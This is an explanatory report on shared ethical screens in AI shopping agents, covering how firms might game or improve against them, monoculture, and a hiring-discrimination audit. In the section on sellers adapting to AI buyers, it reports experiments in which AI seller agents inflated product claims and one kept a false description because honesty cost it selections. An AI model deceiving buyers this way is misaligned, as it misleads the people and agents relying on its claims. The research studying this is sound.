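# Shared ethical screens in AI shopping agents: gaming, diversity, secrecy, randomization and fairness to firms

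## Ethical screens in AI shopping agents, and what it means to share one

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to look for products on a person's behalf, and often to buy them too. Examples include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. An ethical screen is a rule by which such an agent excludes or demotes a firm's products because of the firm's conduct, such as its hiring or treatment of animals, rather than the price or quality of its goods. The screen operator sets the criteria and picks the data, and could be the AI company, an outside ratings body or the user. A shared screen is one whose criteria, data or model many agents use at once.

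Sharing an ethical screen makes sense because finding out how a firm treats job applicants, for example, can take months of work, which no shopper will do before buying a kettle. But a firm that faces the same test everywhere has a lot to gain by passing it, and may find it cheaper to learn how to pass the test than to change its conduct. Possible defenses include using many different screens, keeping the criteria private and choosing the checks at random. Each of these can also hurt honest firms, because it is hard to dispute a rule that one cannot see or predict. Nobody appears to have tested a shared ethical screen in deployed shopping agents. The existing evidence comes from formal models, experiments with AI buyers and sellers, and older ratings that many buyers relied on.

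### Where a screen would act

A shopping agent retrieves candidate products, ranks them against the request, and then makes either a suggestion or a purchase. Reuters observed this process in November 2026, when it gave Muse $200 and asked for gifts for five fictional relatives. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that Muse asked about the recipients, made suggestions, waited for approval and then placed orders, some of which failed.

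An agent could apply a screen at any of these points. Screening at retrieval keeps the firm's products off the list, and screening at ranking moves them down it. At purchase, the agent could still warn the user or refuse. Some of these screens are much easier to notice than others. When Reuters asked for athletic shoes, Muse set itself a $60 limit and suggested only Skechers. It included Nike and Adidas after the testers told it to raise the shoe budget, though both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. Nothing suggests that ethics played a part, but an ethical screen at the same stage would have looked the same from outside, because neither the shopper nor the missing brand would learn why the brand was left out.

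The user can also ask for a screen. McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* gives a sample request for four gifts under $75, with the instruction to "prefer sustainable brands". The user chose that preference but hasn't explained what counts as sustainable or where to look it up, so the model fills in both. If a million people type those three words into agents that run on the same model, each may believe they are applying their own standard, when in practice they are all using the model's.

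Shoppers' ethical standards vary. Van der Sluis, Azzopardi and Meier (2025), in *From Query to Conscience*, surveyed 601 consumers and classed 27% as highly ethically minded, 44% as moderately so and 29% as having little interest. Someone in the middle group might care about the environment but not about employment rights, or the reverse. Shopping platforms often give people no way to filter by such concerns. A default screen would give them one, but any single default would suit only some of its users.

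### The parts of a screen, and a worked example

An ethical screen has four parts. The criterion is the conduct at issue, such as racial discrimination in hiring. The data are whatever the operator uses to measure that conduct. The threshold is the score at which a firm fails, and the consequence is what then happens to its products, such as exclusion or a lower rank. Agents can share any of these parts without sharing the rest.

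A screen that excludes firms with poor grades for racial discrimination in hiring is a useful example because the economists Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) have published such grades in *A Discrimination Report Card*. They started with the 2018 Fortune 500 and settled on 108 firms whose entry-level hiring they could audit. For each firm, they aimed to find 125 vacancies, each in a different US county, and to send every vacancy four pairs of fictitious applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one, while schooling, past jobs and other details varied at random. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent about 84,000 applications, up to 1,000 per firm, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

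Even 1,000 applications give only a noisy estimate of one firm's contact gap, so a plain league table would contain many mistakes. Kline and colleagues therefore scored each judgment about which of two firms discriminates more. A correct ordering scores λ, a reversed one scores −1, and a tie scores 0. If the probability that firm A is worse is p, ranking A as worse scores λp − (1 − p) on average, which beats a tie only when p is greater than 1/(1 + λ). They treated an error as four times as bad as a correct ordering is good, which sets λ at 1/4 and the threshold for p at 80%. They applied this trade-off to every pair among 97 firms at once, requiring the orderings to be consistent with one another. This produced a handful of grades, with ties between firms that the data cannot separate.

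Grading firms on the experiment's data alone gives three grades, with an expected 3.9% of firm pairs in the wrong order. Kline and colleagues also produced a version that accounts for each firm's industry, since industry explains more than half of the variation between firms. This version has four grades and an expected 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order. The nine firms with the worst grade, as a group, contact white applicants 23% more often than Black applicants. The eleven firms with the best grade show very small gaps.

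This is good evidence that the firms at the bottom, as a group, treat Black applicants worse than the firms at the top do, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them. The 5.6% is a share of pairs of firms, not the chance that a particular firm has the wrong grade. It also counts tied pairs, which cannot be in the wrong order, so the error rate must be higher among pairs with different grades. A pair that only just clears the 80% bar has about a one in five chance of being in the wrong order. When industry is left out of the grading, only two firms get the worst grade, so at least seven of the nine are there partly because of how other employers in their industry behaved.

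The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers and covered only entry-level vacancies, and firms may have changed their hiring procedures since 2021. Kline and colleagues state that their estimates are not a legal assessment that any company broke anti-discrimination law. They suggest that regulators could use the grades to decide where to investigate, whereas a screen would penalize firms based on their grades without an investigation. The screen's operator would also need a policy for the many sellers that have no grade, because if those sellers pass automatically, a large employer can lose sales simply for having been tested.

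Agents can share one part of a screen, such as its criterion and data, and differ on another, such as its cutoff. If two agents both use the four-grade version, a lenient one might exclude only the nine firms with the worst grade, while a strict one might buy only from the eleven with the best, excluding 86 of the 97. Firms in the middle grades would then pass only the lenient agent's screen.

Agents could also use the same data but different criteria. The fictitious applicants had male and female names, and Kline and colleagues used the same applications to grade firms on gender, finding a negligible gap at most of them. Or two operators might both screen for racial discrimination but use different data, with one relying on the *Report Card* and the other counting court settlements. Even agents that share a criterion and the raw applications can use different statistical methods, as the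 increase from two worst-graded firms to nine shows.

Two AI companies could advertise quite different ethics policies and still buy the same data on how firms score. Gaming is probably more of a concern with the data than with the policies, because a firm has some influence over its scores but usually none over what an operator cares about.

### Monoculture and polyculture

Kline and colleagues hoped that publication would work through the "decentralized reactions of employees, customers, and leaders". A shared screen would centralize the customers' part of that reaction. This is usually called monoculture, where many decision makers use the same evaluation method, as opposed to polyculture, where they use different ones. The analogy comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

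*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formalizes the idea. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for everyone who uses it. Under two conditions on how rankings err, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the firms' own evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would have done better on average had neither used it. This happens because the firm that hires second from a shared ranking gets the runner-up, errors included, whereas a separate ranking would have provided an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

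This theorem is about a model, and only part of it applies to shopping. In the model, two employers cannot hire the same candidate, but two shopping agents can recommend the same kettle. The model also excludes gaming, because candidates have fixed qualities and do nothing to raise their rank. The vocabulary still applies, as does the warning that a method can be the best choice for each user and still do harm when everyone picks it.

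A shared ethical screen raises three worries that are easily confused. The first is that a common test gives firms more reason to learn how to pass it without changing their conduct. The second is that one mistaken grade could exclude a blameless firm from every agent that uses the screen. The third is that, even without gaming or mistakes, enough agents using the same screen could together penalize a firm far more than any one shopper or operator intended.

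### Shopping agents in late 2026

For now that combined penalty would be small. Agents complete 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide by number and 0.2% by value, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese report on the American holiday season. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. Surveys cited by Reuters put the share of shoppers who buy through agents much higher in China (39%) than in the United States (8%).

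Completed purchases may also be the wrong measure, because an agent that screens products when it ranks them affects what people see, even if they then pay for the goods themselves. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in online sales during Cyber Week, or about a fifth. "Influence" is a broad term, and EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) gives a much lower figure, roughly 3% of US online sales, for what it calls AI-driven commerce. The reach of a screen applied at the ranking stage presumably lies between these two figures.

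Many retailers block or restrict AI shopping agents. The testing firm Human Forward tried 200 sites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, 凤凰网 reports. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse shopping bot in September, but *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the two companies were in talks to lift the block. eBay's user agreement bars agents from placing orders without human review. Its spokesperson says this is not a blanket ban, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*. United Airlines and Kohl's also restrict agents. etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026) reports that Walmart and Sephora allow agents, while Gap and Coach let them browse but not check out.

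Some blocks are accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's human-verification prompts have stopped Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. A firm that vanished from an agent's suggestions would therefore find it hard to tell whether the cause was an ethical screen, a retailer's policy or a security check that blocked the agent by accident.

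Agents also make many ordinary mistakes. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents did not ask, for example, whether the television had to work for gaming. The same agents seem unlikely to reliably trace a product to its maker and then find that maker's hiring record.

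It is harder to establish whether any major assistant applies an ethical screen by default. The closest evidence comes from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which put Muse, Dots and two other agents through 11,307 shopping runs in October and November. According to etailment's *Walmart lässt KI-Agenten einkaufen*, the agents chose mainly on price and ratings, and when two merchants charged the same, they picked the one with better return terms in 86% of tests. The firms' conduct is not among the reported reasons. However, the testers were not looking for an ethical screen, and such results cannot establish what the AI companies' own policies provide for. Until somebody documents a default ethical screen, it is best treated as a possibility. The Prompting Company, a start-up that helped run the tests, sells firms a service that makes their products more visible in AI answers, so there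 is already a business in influencing what agents pick.

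## Gaming a screen and improving as a firm

A firm that fails an ethical screen can raise its score by improving, which means changing the conduct the operator wants to measure, or by gaming the screen, which means raising the score without changing that conduct. A retailer that favors white applicants could improve by ending that practice. It could also game the screen, and raise its score just as much, by working out which applications come from auditors and treating only those fairly.

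*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates gaming with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might use it. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for tactics that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. A screen operator has reason to use the word more broadly, since a false claim about hiring also raises a firm's score without changing how it hires.

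Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction exact. They separate the quality that matters, Y, from the verdict of the rule, Ŷ. For a hiring screen, Y is how fairly the firm hires and Ŷ is whether it passes. Gaming changes Ŷ but not Y, while improvement changes both. The improvement that a rule f produces is then

I(f) = average Y after firms respond to f − average Y if they had not responded.

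The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. A firm that would have reformed anyway adds nothing to I(f). Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most firms game it, as long as a few reform a lot. Miller and colleagues therefore also define I(f) for individuals.

### The firm's choice as a model

Hardt and colleagues' model has two players, here a screen operator and a firm. The operator moves first and publishes a rule f. The firm has features x, which are the facts about it that the screen can observe, and the rule turns these into +1 (pass) or −1 (fail). Knowing the rule, the firm can change its features from x to some other value z at a cost c(x, z). Staying put is free. The firm picks the z that maximizes

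f(z) − c(x, z).

Passing is worth 2 more to a firm than failing, the difference between +1 and −1. A firm that already passes does nothing, while a firm that fails finds the passing z that costs least to reach and moves there if that cost is below 2. Podimata's (2025) survey of this research, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes a variant in which passing is worth an adjustable amount γ. For a shopping screen, γ would depend on how much business the firm loses by failing, and so partly on how many agents use the screen.

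Suppose that a screen passes firms whose measured contact gap is 10% or less, and that a retailer contacts white applicants 23% more often than Black applicants. So x is 23%, and z needs to be 10%. Suppose also that passing is worth $2 million to the retailer, so that one unit in the formula is $1 million. With invented costs, its options look like this:

| Option | f(z) | Cost | f(z) − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
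| Do nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spot likely test applications and treat only those fairly | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reform recruitment | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The retailer games the screen. If the auditors hid their applications better, so that spotting them cost $1.8 million, gaming would yield −0.8 and the retailer would reform instead. If gaming and reforming each cost more than $2 million, it would do neither and accept its exclusion.

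The original model doesn't distinguish between the two ways of passing. c(x, z) is the cost of getting from 23% to 10%, however the firm does it, and the operator's payoff is the probability that the final verdict matches the correct verdict on the firm's *original* features. As Podimata explains, this approach treats every response as gaming. If the retailer reformed and then passed, that would count as a mistake, because the firm deserved to fail before it changed. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but the operator of an ethical screen presumably wants firms to reform.

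Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, model participants who can game a test, improve, or do both. Gaming costs less per unit than improvement, and the test measures only the sum of the two, so anyone facing a single test will only game. Redesigning the test cannot change that, so the operator would need something else, such as a subsidy for improvement. A series of tests can make improvement worthwhile, because improvement carries over to the next test, with some decay, while gaming has to be repeated each time. Huang and colleagues show that if the tests get harder in suitably small steps, participants who never game can do better in the long run than those who never improve. An annual hiring audit with a slowly rising standard would have roughly this structure. However, a badly designed series can let wholly unqualified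 participants reach very high levels by gaming alone.

Operators can also try to make gaming harder. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule produces improvement even though it uses only a proxy, meaning something that reflects quality but doesn't affect it. This happens when changing the proxy and its underlying cause together takes less effort than changing the proxy alone. A well-hidden audit with fictitious applicants works in a similar way. Treating those applicants fairly helps nobody, but a firm that cannot tell them apart from real applicants has to treat the real ones fairly as well.

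### What a firm might do

A seller's easiest response is probably to rewrite its claims, for example by adding "inclusive employer" to its product pages. This can only work on a screen that relies on what firms write about themselves, such as an agent told to prefer sustainable brands that judges them by their listings. It would not change a grade based on an audit like the one Kline and colleagues used.

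A firm could also collect badges. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online store called ACES, attaching "Overall Pick" tags to products at random. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, they estimate that the tag raises the selection rate of a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tag is a platform's endorsement, not an ethical label, but if agents respond to ethical labels in the same way, firms will want whichever label is easiest to get. Whether collecting that label counts as gaming depends on what the firm had to change to earn it.

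A more elaborate tactic is to move the bad conduct to something the screen doesn't measure. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, warn that audits of callbacks may miss bias that appears only at later stages of hiring, or against applicants with other levels of qualification. A firm could contact every applicant and then discriminate at the interview, which would cut its measured callback gap to zero without increasing the number of Black applicants it hires.

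To behave well only during tests, a firm must recognize them. Kline and colleagues tried to keep firms from recognizing their audit by sending pairs of applications a day or two apart and never reusing a name, phone number or email address at the same firm. Employers responded to about 24% of the applications, which suggests that they found the applicants plausible. But these firms had little reason to look for an audit, and they would look harder if their sales depended on the result.

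Finally, the firm could change how it hires. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at firms whose callbacks came from fewer phone numbers, which they treat as a sign of centralized recruiting. If centralization makes hiring fairer, an operator could encourage improvement by giving firms credit for it. But if fair-minded firms are just more likely to centralize, a biased firm could reorganize its recruiting and get the credit while staying as biased as before. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement has to solve causal problems of this kind. An operator can avoid part of the problem by measuring callbacks instead of management practices, because it then doesn't have to know which reforms work.

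### Hard cases

Suppose that a retailer learns that audits sample only entry-level jobs, and reforms its hiring for those jobs alone. Applicants for those jobs now get fairer treatment, so the retailer has improved if the screen's criterion is entry-level hiring. If the criterion is hiring in general, the retailer has improved by less than its score suggests, and a shopper who takes the grade as a verdict on the whole firm will think too well of it. The retailer would be gaming the screen if it instead moved its most biased recruiters from entry-level to management hiring, since it might then discriminate as much as before. An operator can avoid some of this confusion by stating a criterion no broader than its data support.

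A firm can also close its contact gap by contacting fewer white applicants. If it used to contact 25% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and now contacts 20% of each, it no longer discriminates at this stage, but Black applicants are no more likely to be contacted. This is an improvement if the screen is meant to reduce discrimination. An operator who wants more Black applicants to be contacted should measure their contact rate instead of the gap.

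Sometimes a firm has to game a screen to get the verdict it deserves. Suppose an operator wants to pass every firm with a true gap of 10% or less, but sets the cutoff at 5% because firms can easily take five points off their measured gaps. A firm with a true gap of 8% now fails unless it lowers its measured gap by three points without changing its conduct. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the general problem that the threat of manipulation forces people who are fully qualified, and identifiably so, to put extra effort into passing. As Miller and colleagues note, calling something gaming often implies that it is bad, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Here the gaming makes the verdict more accurate, and the objection is to the burden on a firm that had already done enough.

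Some firms also cannot be tested. Kline and colleagues had to leave some firms out of later rounds of their audit because the firms' job portals had new technical barriers. Nothing suggests that these firms were trying to avoid the audit, and a firm can have ordinary security reasons for adding such a barrier. But if an operator passes every firm that it has no data on, a firm can pass by blocking the audit just as it can by earning a good grade.

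### Evidence that sellers adapt to AI buyers

Firms can now have an AI model rewrite their claims, and two experiments show what may follow. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues showed a shopping agent eight listings copied from Amazon and had it choose one to buy. They repeated this 200 times for each type of product, shuffling the positions, to find each listing's market share. Then they picked a random listing that had made at least one sale. GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, received a screenshot of the store, the product's features and the sales figures, and suggested a more appealing title under instructions not to make up features. The researchers reran the 200 trials with the new title and the same shuffles, so that only the wording differed.

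In 75% of the combinations of product type and buying model, the new title made no statistically significant difference. In the other 25%, market share rose by 9 to 24 percentage points. The average gain across all products was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front and added "large", although the mousepad itself hadn't changed. This was one rewrite by one seller, though, and the buying models are now more than a year old.

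In *Toolflation* (October 2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues let every seller rewrite its description over many rounds. The products were real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, that look up facts such as a product's price or an account's number of followers. The researchers first ran every tool to find out which ones could answer each of 360 questions per platform. In each round, a buyer agent chose a tool for every question, based only on descriptions of up to 300 characters. Before the next round, an AI seller for each tool could revise the tool's description. The seller had seen a sample of the tool's output and was told to aim to be selected more often, but it was neither encouraged to exaggerate nor asked to be honest.

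Tang and colleagues ran 20 markets, covering five seller models, two buyer agents and both platforms. In all 20, the descriptions claimed more over time. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions promised an average of 0.4 types of fact that the tool did not return for most products. By the final rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

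Under the four milder models, buyers got answers about as often as before, or more often. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly identical, and buyers mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The best Amazon tool's share of the choices fell from about 63% to 11%. One seller described its database of seller contacts as a product tool and got up to 53 selections a round, although the database could not answer any of the questions. The seller twice went back to describing it as a seller database, and both times the selections stopped until it restored the false description.

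The exaggeration was easy to reduce. In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools return. Buyers succeeded 94% of the time with that sentence and 41% without it. But vendors write their seller agents' instructions, and a vendor who gains from exaggeration may leave the sentence out.

Neither experiment tested ethical criteria. The sellers also had no way to improve their products, so the results don't show how often firms would choose gaming over real improvement. The results are most relevant to screens that rely on firms' own descriptions, where the problem could be worse than in *Toolflation*. A buyer who picks a useless data tool finds out when no answer arrives, but a shopper who buys a kettle from a firm that falsely claims to hire fairly won't discover the lie by using the kettle. Tang and colleagues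 suggest that platforms show, next to each tool's description, their own records of what the tool returns. For hiring, the nearest equivalent would be the results of an independent audit.

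## Does sharing a screen strengthen the incentive to game it?

Firms may try harder to game a shared screen than any one of several separate screens, because by passing it they reach every agent's users at once. Hedden and Raghavan discuss this worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which reviews objections to monoculture, mostly in hiring. In April 2026 they wrote that versions of the worry often came up in conversation but that they had not seen it raised in the literature.

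Related ideas had appeared elsewhere. Sauder and Espeland (2006), in *Strength in Numbers?*, wrote about the advantages of having several law school rankings. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, described shared shopping agents as "a single predictable target" three months before Hedden and Raghavan's paper. Applied to ethical screens, the argument has three premises:

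1. The more sales depend on a screen, the more a firm gains by passing it.
2. Gaming a screen costs about the same however many agents use it.
3. A trick works on only one screen, while improvement helps on all of them.

If all three hold, a firm that faces one shared screen can keep all its sales by paying for a single trick. If it faced many screens, it would need a new trick for each and may find it cheaper to improve.

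### A worked example

Suppose a retailer makes $10 million of sales through agents that screen for hiring discrimination, split equally among n screens. Gaming a screen costs $1 million. Improving its hiring costs the retailer $4 million once and passes every screen. If we treat sales as pure profit for simplicity, the retailer nets $(10 − n) million by gaming every screen and $6 million by improving. The last column of the table is for a second retailer, whose hiring would cost $12 million to reform.

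| Number of screens | Gaming all of them | Improving, at a cost of $4m | Improving, at a cost of $12m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | $6m | −$2m |
| 4 | $6m | $6m | −$2m |
| 5 | $5m | $6m | −$2m |
| 10 | $0 | $6m | −$2m |
| 11 | −$1m | $6m | −$2m |

The first retailer games a single shared screen but improves its hiring when there are five. The second never improves, because reform would cost more than the sales at stake. It games all five screens. With more than 10 screens, each controls less than $1 million of sales, so the second retailer stops gaming them and accepts exclusion.

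Going from one screen to five therefore makes a firm improve instead of gaming only if improving would cost it between $1 million and $5 million. Firms with lower costs would have improved anyway, and firms with higher costs game either way. With five screens, the second retailer also spends $5 million on tricks instead of $1 million, which benefits only the people who sell the tricks.

A single operator can get the same result without splitting the screen. If five operators pool their checking budgets and this raises the cost of gaming the shared screen from $1 million to $5 million, the first retailer nets $5 million by gaming and $6 million by improving, as it would with five screens. Any cost above $4 million makes improving more profitable. This retailer's choice depends on the total cost of gaming every screen, which can be raised either by making one screen harder to game or by adding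 more screens.

### How much the size of the prize matters

The first premise is true, but it supports the argument less than one might expect. If the first retailer's sales double to $20 million, gaming one screen nets $19 million and improvement nets $16 million. With five screens, gaming nets $15 million and improvement still nets $16 million. The retailer therefore games a single screen and improves when there are five, as it did before, because the extra sales raise the return on both options by the same amount.

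A bigger prize matters more to a firm that would otherwise do nothing. If the prize were $20 million, the second retailer would net $8 million by improving, and would choose to do so if there were more than 12 screens. Agents now complete well under 1% of online purchases, so many firms may not bother to game a screen or to improve. Both gaming and improvement should become more common as shared screens control more sales.

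The stronger reason to worry about high stakes is that they can make the scores less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise their score. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. Suppose one retailer has a contact gap of 10% and no talent for deception, while another has a gap of 23% and a recruiting team that is good at spotting auditors. If little depends on the grades, neither games the audit and it ranks them correctly, but if a lot depends on them, the second may get the better grade.

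Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. This comes closest to formalizing the worry about sharing. When another agent starts using a published set of hiring grades, firms have a little more reason to manipulate the grades, which may then become less reliable for every agent already using them. But the result is about what observers can learn, and it doesn't show that firms will choose gaming over improvement.

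What a firm gains from gaming a screen can also depend on its competitors. *Rating the Rankings*, an article in the magazine Contexts, describes how a law school can rise in a ranking only if another falls, which encourages schools to spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not the spending has educational merit. An agent that recommends the three most ethical sellers would create the same kind of competition. An honest firm could lose its place because a rival found a trick, and might then feel forced to use the trick too. A screen that passes every firm above a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

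### What a trick costs

The second premise is most plausible for written claims. A seller that adds "inclusive employer" to its product pages pays for the edit once, whether one agent reads it or a million do. Learning to recognize an auditor's fictitious applications is also mostly a one-time expense.

But the cost of gaming depends on how well the operator checks firms, and splitting one screen among several operators can make the checks worse. If five operators split the budget for an audit like Kline and colleagues', each could send a firm at most 200 applications instead of 1,000, and the margin of error on each firm's contact gap would be more than twice as large. Each would also have less money to disguise the applications. In the worked example, gaming five screens costs $5 million only because each is as hard to game as the single screen. If each small operator's screen cost $500,000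 to game, the first retailer would game all five for $2.5 million.

Sharing a screen makes a bigger checking budget possible but doesn't guarantee one. An operator that supplies most of the market may keep the money it saves, particularly if its customers cannot tell a good audit from a bad one.

A single operator can also commit to a policy that competing operators would find hard to sustain. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik study a designer who sees a manipulable signal and tries to infer the natural action behind it. A search engine, for example, judges a website's relevance from its contents, but those contents also reflect how willing the owners are to engage in search engine optimization. Frankel and Kartik explain in their slides, titled *Improving Information*, that the designer does better by committing to give the signal less weight than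 its accuracy justifies, because websites then have less reason to manipulate and the signal becomes more accurate.

Once the signal is more accurate, however, the designer is tempted to rely on it more. Frankel and Kartik list Google's search engine and Amazon's product rankings among the cases where the designer can resist. A competitive market, such as lending based on credit scores, instead settles on whatever use of the data looks best after the fact. By the same logic, a dominant screen operator could promise to move a badly graded firm a few places down the list instead of excluding it, which would give firms less reason to fake their grades. This would also weaken the reward for improvement. The basic version of the model ignores that drawback because its designer cares only about measuring firms as they already are.

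### Why improvement can beat tricks that are cheaper

The third premise has the most formal support. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get people to improve even though gaming is easier. This model is separate from their later theorem on monoculture. A person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the effort, but only features that depend on it:

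F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + ...).

Here x_1 is the effort spent on the first action, and α_1i is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function f_i turns the total contribution from all actions into a score, with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the scores into a grade, and the person divides their effort to get the best grade.

In the paper's main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which helps with both. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds only 2 to each. If the student has six hours, studying earns 12 points on each piece of work, or 24 in total, while any mix of cheating and copying earns 18 in total. The student therefore studies if the two scores count equally. If only the test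 counts, the student cheats, because that earns 18 points on the test and studying earns 12. With these numbers, studying is the best choice as long as each piece of work gets between one-third and two-thirds of the weight.

Kleinberg and Raghavan derive a general condition from how much bad effort it takes to replace good effort. To give up an hour of studying without losing points, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the swap wastes 20 minutes. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the swap would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study. When some such scheme can produce the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

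The same reasoning extends to n features, each with its own trick. If a dollar spent on a trick raises its feature r times as much as a dollar of improvement does, matching that dollar of improvement on all n features takes n/r dollars of tricks, so improvement can be the better choice only if n is at least r. With one feature, the evaluator fails as soon as the trick is cheaper than improvement, but with five, tricks have to be more than five times as cost-effective. In the worked example r is 4, so the first retailer's two options break even at four screens.

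However, in this model one teacher gives both the test and the homework. The number of different things the evaluator measures matters, not the number of evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan's other example is a review platform that ranks restaurants by both their reviews and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures. A shared hiring screen could work similarly by combining an audit of callbacks with, for example, records of whom the firm hires. A retailer that learned to spot test applications would then do well only on the audit. So the third premise is a good argument against relying on a single measurement, but a much weaker one against sharing a screen.

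The premise can also fail in two ways. First, a trick that works on one screen might work on others, as a well-written false claim probably would if the agents all trust sellers' descriptions. Second, improvement might not help on every screen. If five screens judge hiring, animal welfare, emissions, tax and privacy, a retailer that reforms its hiring passes only one. In the worked example, it would pay $4 million to keep $2 million of sales, so it would never improve, but it would still earn $1 million from each screen it gamed. Diversity encourages improvement only when the screens measure the same conduct in different ways.

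Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, but the operator of an ethical screen often won't know this. They also assume that people want the highest possible score, whereas many firms will only want to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to real screens because it studies people who want a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the result.

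### Hedden and Raghavan's assessment

Hedden and Raghavan accept that the effort model, which Raghavan helped to write, might support the worry. Gaming raises one score by a lot and doesn't change the others, while improvement raises every score by less, so gaming works best when there is only one evaluation to target. They then give two reasons why this doesn't settle the matter in favor of polyculture.

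A job candidate who faces many algorithms can still pick one employer, or a few, and game theirs. This may greatly improve the candidate's chances there, while real improvement would help only a little with every employer. College admissions would be similar if half of colleges accepted only the SAT and half only the ACT. A student who cannot prepare for both exams can choose one and apply only to the colleges that accept it.

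This objection is stronger in hiring than in shopping, because a candidate needs only one job while a seller wants sales from every agent. In the worked example, where the screens control equal sales, if gaming one screen is worthwhile for a firm, gaming all of them is too. The objection applies when the screens control unequal sales. Suppose one of the five controls $8 million of sales and the other four control $500,000 each. The first retailer can game the big screen alone and net $7 million, which is more than the $6 million it would net by improving. If a few AI companies end up with most of the shopping traffic, adding several small rivals with their own screens would do little to discourage gaming.

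The second reason is that an operator can combine many algorithms into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. The result is still a monoculture, because everyone uses the combined score, but firms can no longer target one component and ignore the rest. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that firms will then do better by improving than by gaming, provided that improving raises the average more.

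That condition depends heavily on how the ensemble combines its scores. Suppose the five screens become one ensemble that controls all $10 million of sales, and each component still costs $1 million to game. If a firm has to pass all five, gaming nets $5 million, so the first retailer improves instead. If it has to pass only three, gaming nets $7 million, so the retailer games them. An ensemble that accepts a pass on any one component would be no better than a single screen, because the retailer would game the easiest one and net $9 million. An average can have a similar weakness if one very high score makes up for several poor ones.

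An ensemble that requires a firm to pass all five screens is the hardest to game, but it gives an honest firm five chances to fail by mistake. Operators would also have to cooperate to build an ensemble, and Hedden and Raghavan think it is unclear whether ensembles are feasible in practice.

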